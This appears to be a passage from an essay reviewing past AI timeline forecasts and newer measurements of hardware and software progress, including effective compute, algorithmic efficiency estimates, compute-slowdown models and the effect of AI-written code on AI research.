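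Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) pointed out that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" rather than a model or an argument. Moravec, Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her, and Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's field for AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*

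| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect AGI within 10 to 25 years, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". They may know more, or they may have entered the field because they were already optimistic. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* gives the second explanation, and adds that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

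Armstrong and Sotala's best criticism of the hardware forecasters, which doesn't depend on the faulty column, is that they often derived a date for AI from Moore's law without showing that AI needs no new insights. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", progress that follows from enough work and money, from "insight", whose timing nobody can predict. They considered Moore's law a "wildly successful" prediction and perhaps the ultimate example of grind, but a forecaster can't use it to date AI if AI also needs new insights. One of the forecasts they criticized was Bostrom's 1998 paper, which did claim that no new insights were needed, but only as a wild guess about neuroscience.

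### Who made the predictions

Four years later, Luke Muehlhauser examined a similar collection for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization now called Coefficient Giving. In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) sorted 65 individual forecasts by their origin. Five came from the earliest AI scientists and 18 from a close-knit group of futurists of the 1990s, many of them on the Extropians and SL4 lists. Another 23 came from interviews by one man, Alexander Kruel, in 2011 and 2012. (Muehlhauser counted 29 others, which makes 75 altogether; 19 would fit his total.)

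More than a quarter of the evidence about how people forecast AI came from the small circle that was debating Blue Gene and Flare. Contractors for the institute Yudkowsky co-founded had begun collecting the forecasts, and Muehlhauser suspected that people in other circles would have found different ones. The clustering of predicted dates 16 to 25 years ahead may partly reflect agreement among friends.

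A 1972 survey supports his suspicion. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27 percent expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50. Most of them did not share the optimism for which their field became famous. Armstrong's procedure counts a survey like this as one prediction, the same as a remark by a single enthusiast.

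Some famous examples of optimism are also doubtful. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser did find real overconfidence, however. In 1962 Good guessed that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978, 16 years away. By 1970 he expected it in about 1994, give or take ten years, so the predicted wait had grown to about 24 years.

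Muehlhauser could find only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's. The commercial excitement of the early 1980s produced hardly any dates for human-level AI, because it was mostly about expert systems. Forecasters may have kept using the hardware method simply because it still gave an answer after the failures of the 1960s had made AI researchers cautious.

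The early remarks that have held up best gave wide ranges or no date. John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI project, said in 1977 that AI would take "five to 500 years". He said it needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that tasks like recognizing patterns might require a different kind of computer, in which no single component has an easily described function. He expected small enough components within a decade, but thought the design might be very hard to invent. Neural networks developed much as he predicted two years later, when he wrote that simulating networks of nerve cells had a long-range future but would probably produce nothing spectacular for a decade or two.

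Such remarks are hard to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, complained that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to check and rarely come with probabilities. Yudkowsky did give two-to-one odds on what would happen within two years of "Big Money" entering the field, but it is unclear how much money counts as big, and therefore when the two years began.

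### Yudkowsky's later criticism

Yudkowsky disowned his writings from 2001 and earlier, asking readers to treat them as the work of a different person with the same name. This blanket disavowal doesn't show which of his early arguments he thinks were wrong, and he still uses at least one of them. Yudkowsky (2021) argues again in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that fast sequential processors can do some of the brain's work with far fewer operations.

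The essay is a dialogue that opens with an imaginary Moravec predicting AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky replies that the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about thinking, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only available computing power can be plotted as a steady trend. The imaginary Moravec says that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would move his date by only seven years. But this assumes that the brain is a good guide to what an AI needs. If researchers know too little, a computer a million times as powerful as a brain may not be enough, and if they know a great deal, a much weaker one might be enough.

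The hardware record supports Yudkowsky more strongly than he realized. In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a supercomputer with 10¹³ operations a second by about 2010. In a footnote to his essay, Yudkowsky gives the actual year as 2008 and says Moravec "just about nailed" it. Supercomputers had passed 10¹³ by 2002, and by 2010 the fastest was more than a hundred times as fast as Moravec's estimate required, but this didn't produce human-level AI. The dialogue is unfair to the real Moravec in one way. By 1998 he expected AI only when such power became cheap, and his dates for that have not passed.

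Yudkowsky's main target was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. She used several comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the world, then calculated when developers could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Yudkowsky thought researchers would find a better method long before then, which would make her calculation irrelevant.

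Open Philanthropy's side replied that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the report, which was more to set bounds on the date than to pinpoint it. If developers could eventually build the kind of AI it forecast by applying enormous computing power to known methods, a better method would only bring the date forward. This is a reasonable defense of the report's later dates, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to prepare for 2030 or 2050. Yudkowsky did not accept it, and in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* he blamed the organization's "bad AI timelines" for misdirecting funding.

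In February 2026, Scott Alexander revisited the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He thought Cotra had been right that AI would improve mainly through more computation, and that the completely new approach Yudkowsky expected had not appeared. But her median now looked about twenty years too late. By his account, she had expected effective compute (physical computation multiplied by the gains from better methods) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold a year. A gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years to close at the first rate and less than 12 at the second. Most of the error came from underestimating how quickly software would improve, which was the input Cotra said she had spent the least time on.

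Alexander concluded that Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI before the 2050s, though the prediction he based this on had not come true. Both verdicts are provisional because Alexander was comparing Cotra's median with newer forecasts, which could also be wrong.

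## What do later measurements say about the effect of hardware and software?

Cotra's largest error was about how fast software improves, which early forecasters had hardly tried to measure. They had decades of data on the price and speed of computers but almost nothing comparable for programs. Katja Grace made an early attempt to measure software progress in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), studying problems such as playing chess, factoring large numbers and machine learning. According to Brundage's *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), she found that better algorithms had improved performance 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware had.

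If the same ratio held for AI in general, a forecaster who looked only at Moore's law would miss between a third and a half of the progress. Grace's result also counts against Lanier's "reverse Moore's Law", at least for programs that solve a well-defined problem. Chess programs got better on the same computer, though word processors may have become slower.

### Hardware and software in one unit

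Researchers now measure software progress in the same unit as hardware progress. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train a language model. If a new method produces an equally capable model with a third of the operations, its efficiency gain is 3.

**effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain**

A company that uses 10²⁵ operations with the new method has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵, because it would have needed that many operations with the old one. A chip that triples the company's computing power would have the same effect, so hardware and software are interchangeable under this definition.

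Training compute is the easier of the two to track. *Trends in AI*, which the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. Elsewhere Epoch AI gives a range of four- to sixfold a year since 2020, and names Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as the largest known training run. Moore's law with an 18-month doubling time would give only 1.6-fold a year. Most of the difference comes from companies buying far more chips for each new model.

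AI developers may not be able to keep increasing the computing power of their largest training runs this quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If both trends continued, the share of the world's new chips needed for the largest training run would double every year. If that share were 1 percent today, it would reach 100 percent in less than seven years.

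Training compute is also becoming a poorer guide to ability. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained it with less compute. The company used a smaller model and concentrated on post-training, which follows the main training run and teaches a model, for example, to reason through a problem before answering.

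### Estimating the efficiency gain

Researchers have to infer the efficiency of software from finished models. The simplest way is to choose a level of ability, plot the least compute anyone had needed to reach it by each date, and measure how fast that amount falls. This can give absurd results when there are only a few models at each level. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece from Epoch AI's newsletter, mentions that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the compute. If efficiency rose fivefold every month, it would rise by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

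Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a statistical model instead. No single test covers many years, because new AI models get nearly everything right on old tests and old models get nearly everything wrong on new ones. The researchers therefore put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale by assuming that a model's score depends on the gap between its ability, C, and the test's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Scores from models that took both an easy and a hard test show how the two tests compare in difficulty.

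They then assumed that ability depends on training compute, F, in this way:

**C = k ln F + b**

Here k is how much ability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. After a year of such progress, a company can reach the same ability with about a sixth of the compute, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

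By a rough estimate from the same figures, software accounts for a little over half the progress and computing power for the rest. The ability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have produced about 0.3 of that. But Ho and colleagues estimate that methods contributed between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year, so software's share could be as low as a fifth or as high as nine-tenths.

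The uncertainty is so large because k comes from only twelve models in three families. The Llama 2 family implies that the compute needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. Across all three families, the estimates range from no gain to fiftyfold a year. If extra compute adds little ability, better methods must explain more of the observed progress.

### Why the estimates disagree

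The best-known earlier estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given ability fell about threefold a year. Ho and another group of colleagues published it in 2024, using language models from 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), gives a much higher estimate. It applied the simple method to models from 2023 to 2025 and found that the compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median ability level, or about 60-fold on a weighted average.

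The higher figure depends heavily on one level of ability, at which the compute needed appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year. Leaving that level out of the weighted average reduces the figure to about 25-fold. Grok 3 was the first model to reach that level, using an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is estimated to have used a fraction of that compute, reached it about a week later. The difference between them can't reflect a week of progress, but the fall at this level remains very steep even without Grok 3.

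In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that the method was unreliable because its results were so scattered. The post's author, who had never claimed much precision, gave a personal estimate of 20-fold, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200. The two disagreed more about the method than about the facts. When each predicted how much the compute needed to match one particular model would fall by September 2026, the author said 20-fold and the critic about 13-fold.

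The 2024 estimate and MIRI's also measure different things. The earlier one covers only the main training run, while MIRI's includes post-training improvements. MIRI's also measures how quickly other companies catch up after one reaches a new level, which is easier than reaching it first. A follower can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities and took 3 percent of the compute.

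DistilBERT gave a thirtyfold gain to anyone who wanted to copy the larger model, but somebody had to train that model first. A fast rate of catching up therefore means that superhuman AI would spread quickly once it existed, not that the first such AI would arrive sooner.

Some of the apparent gain may not come from greater efficiency. Newer models often do more computing each time they answer a question, which shifts some of the work from training to use. Their developers may also have trained them on material that resembles the tests. The lower figure is based on the assumption that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Epoch AI concedes that this is clearly false and could make the estimate much too fast or too slow.

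*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates that the compute needed halves every six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one is the 2024 estimate, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one is based on the falling price of using models rather than the cost of training them.

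The best guess in the Epoch AI newsletter is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting post-training, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. Its author says his answer might change from day to day. Forecasters today know the growth of training compute fairly well, but the growth of efficiency only to within a factor of about 25. Even the low end of that range, a doubling every year, is as fast as any hardware doubling time that Moravec used.

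### What a slowdown would cost

Suppose that some milestone is six years away while training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, so the milestone requires 15⁶, or about 11 million, times as much as today. Now suppose the growth of training compute slows to half its former rate on a logarithmic scale. It takes two years instead of one to grow fivefold, which is 2.24-fold a year. Efficiency still triples, so effective compute grows 6.7-fold a year, and the milestone arrives after:

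**6 × (ln 5 + ln 3) / (½ ln 5 + ln 3) ≈ 8.5 years**

The delay is two and a half years. If efficiency improved sixfold a year instead, the delay would be less than two years, because hardware would account for less of the progress.

By the same arithmetic, a better chip now saves much less time. With the 18-month doubling time that Bostrom and others used, a tenfold gain in computing power saved five years. At 15-fold growth a year, effective compute grows tenfold in about ten months, so an unexpected tenfold gain brings the milestone forward by only that long. The saving is smaller because companies would soon have reached the same point anyway by buying more chips and improving their methods, not because chips have become less useful. If spending stopped growing, a better chip would again save years.

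All of this assumes that software would keep improving at the same rate with less hardware. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume the opposite. In their model, researchers find better methods by running experiments, and computing power is the only thing that limits how many they can run. If A is efficiency and E is the computing power available for experiments, then:

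**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate can be steady only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. If A grew faster than that, extra experiments could not make up for the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and progress would slow. In the long run, therefore, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as computing power.

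In the example, halving the growth of computing power then also halves the growth of efficiency, so the milestone moves from six years away to twelve instead of 8.5.

| Growth of computing power | Milestone if software improves at the same rate regardless | Milestone if software slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | 6 years | 6 years |
| 2.5-fold a year (the recent growth in AI chip sales) | 8.1 years | 10.5 years |
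| 2.24-fold a year (half the logarithmic rate) | 8.5 years | 12 years |
| None | 14.8 years | Never |

A hardware gain also brings the milestone forward by more if software progress depends on hardware. An unexpected tenfold gain gives a laboratory the computing power it would otherwise have had about 17 months later. Its experiments speed up too, so the milestone comes about 17 months sooner instead of ten.

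Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to the "time horizon" that the nonprofit METR measures. This is the length of software task that an AI system completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. The time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They used OpenAI's projections of its own spending, under which the growth of its computing power slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, the model projects that AI systems will reach month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. If the systems have to succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed more because a larger part of the wait falls after the slowdown.

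The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues checked one of its predictions on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They found that the time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, but leveled off somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider this result decisive. Their model also leaves out human researchers, or assumes that the research staff would stop growing when the computers did.

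A change of pace in 2024 is harder for them to explain. Ho and colleagues found that the ability of leading models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year throughout the period since 2020. If progress were strictly proportional to computing power, the growth rate of computing power should have nearly doubled too. Computing power for experiments may have grown faster than computing power for training, but better data and post-training are at least as likely an explanation. The true delay from a slowdown is therefore probably between the values in the table's two columns.

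### One idea that improves with scale

Software may also depend on hardware more directly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small networks with and without various improvements and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding improvements that other researchers had measured brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

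Most of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer, which replaced an older type of network, the LSTM, after 2017. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a low standard of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extended to the compute used by a typical notable model in 2017, the trend gives a factor of 77. At the level typical of 2023, the switch to an early form of the transformer gives a factor of 352, and the leading models used more compute than that. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more data gave another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the gain the researchers could reconstruct.

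On this account, a company that adopted the transformer in 2017 became more efficient every year by using bigger computers, even if its researchers had no further ideas. This gain appears in the usual estimates as steady software progress, but most of it would have stopped if computers had stopped growing.

The rate of progress even depends on the baseline. In a series of ever larger transformers that use the "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network works on each word, efficiency grows by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs. It doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because the mixture-of-experts models are about twice as efficient as those at every size.

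Epoch AI thinks this explanation is partly right but warns against relying on one paper. The experiments were tiny, and Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate the trend for LSTMs by about five orders of magnitude. They also did not test improvements in data, which may matter just as much. Companies spend billions of dollars on data, and an advantage that depends on scale can't explain why models have kept improving even when training compute hardly grew.

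The transformer is still the best measured example of a software idea that could have moved the date. If the factor of 352 is right, a company without transformers would have needed about 350 times as much computing power to match a typical notable model of 2023. At fivefold growth a year, reaching that level would take more than three and a half years. This is an upper limit on how much the transformer moved the date, since someone else might have invented it a year later or found another good replacement for the LSTM.

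An idea whose benefit appears only at large scale is also hard to recognize. Someone with a small computer in 2017 might have measured a modest gain and dropped the idea. Small tests can also make an idea look better than it is. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Researchers therefore need big computers to find out which ideas work, as Yudkowsky had suspected in the argument over Blue Gene. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments rather than for training its finished models or serving customers. The need to test ideas at large scale may be the reason.

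### Could AI researchers do without more chips?

If AI systems took over AI research, they might cause a software intelligence explosion, in which software improves very fast. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if such an explosion is possible, limits on hardware would not prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly.

The outcome depends on a number usually called the returns to research, r. Every time researchers double the total work ever done on AI software, its efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips, and doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Each doubling of the total work then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's half-serious series. If r is 1, every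 doubling takes the same time. If r is one-half, each doubling takes 1.4 times as long, and the explosion dies out.

Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, they contain two errors with opposite effects. They assume that efficiency improves only threefold a year, and a higher figure would make r several times larger. They also credit all of this improvement to research effort. If much of it came from using old ideas on bigger computers, r is smaller, and AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would soon make little further progress. The newsletter's author leans towards thinking that computing power would be a serious bottleneck, but gives about a 15 percent chance that software improves by five orders of magnitude in a year.

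Economists ask how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other, which ρ measures in their formula. In 2025 Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this from data on four AI companies and got contradictory answers. In one version of their model, extra researchers could easily make up for a lack of computing power. In the other, where they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, extra researchers helped very little. The data were too sparse to show which version is right, and measurement has not yet settled what is in effect the disagreement between Moravec and Hanson about firing researchers to buy supercomputers.

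### When AI writes the code

Language models now save programmers far more time than Flare or any other new programming language could have. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from a few percent before February 2025.

If programming had been the main obstacle, Anthropic's progress should have become several times faster. In its September 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5.5, the company reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. This result is compatible with a smaller speedup, such as 50 percent.

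Brooks's argument about programming tools explains how both reports can be true. Suppose that writing code takes up 30 percent of the time in AI research, and that AI removes four-fifths of it. Research then takes 76 percent as long, so it goes about 1.3 times as fast. For the same reduction in coding time to double the pace, writing code would have to take up more than 60 percent of the time to begin with. These figures are optimistic, since they leave out the time people spend checking what the AI wrote. And if researchers mostly wait for experiments to finish, faster coding only makes the queue for the computers longer.

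If AI-written code makes software improve 1.3 times as fast, on a logarithmic scale, the milestone that was six years away in the example arrives about eight months sooner. If AI-written code doubles the rate, so that efficiency grows ninefold a year instead of threefold, the milestone arrives about 1.7 years sooner. Both figures assume that computing power for experiments keeps up with the researchers.

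People outside the companies could look for such a speedup in the test scores of new models. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress and found that their method would usually detect it within two to three months. But the method raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the simulations in which nothing had changed, and it can't identify what caused a speedup. The speedup they found in real test scores came in April 2024, before AI wrote much of Anthropic's code.

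Sarma and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research, though competition and the fear of regulation give them reasons not to share the results. They suggest that forecasters who expect AI to take a long time should reconsider once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Anthropic had passed that point by May 2026 when measured by the share of its code written by AI, but its pace of progress did not clearly show this even by September.
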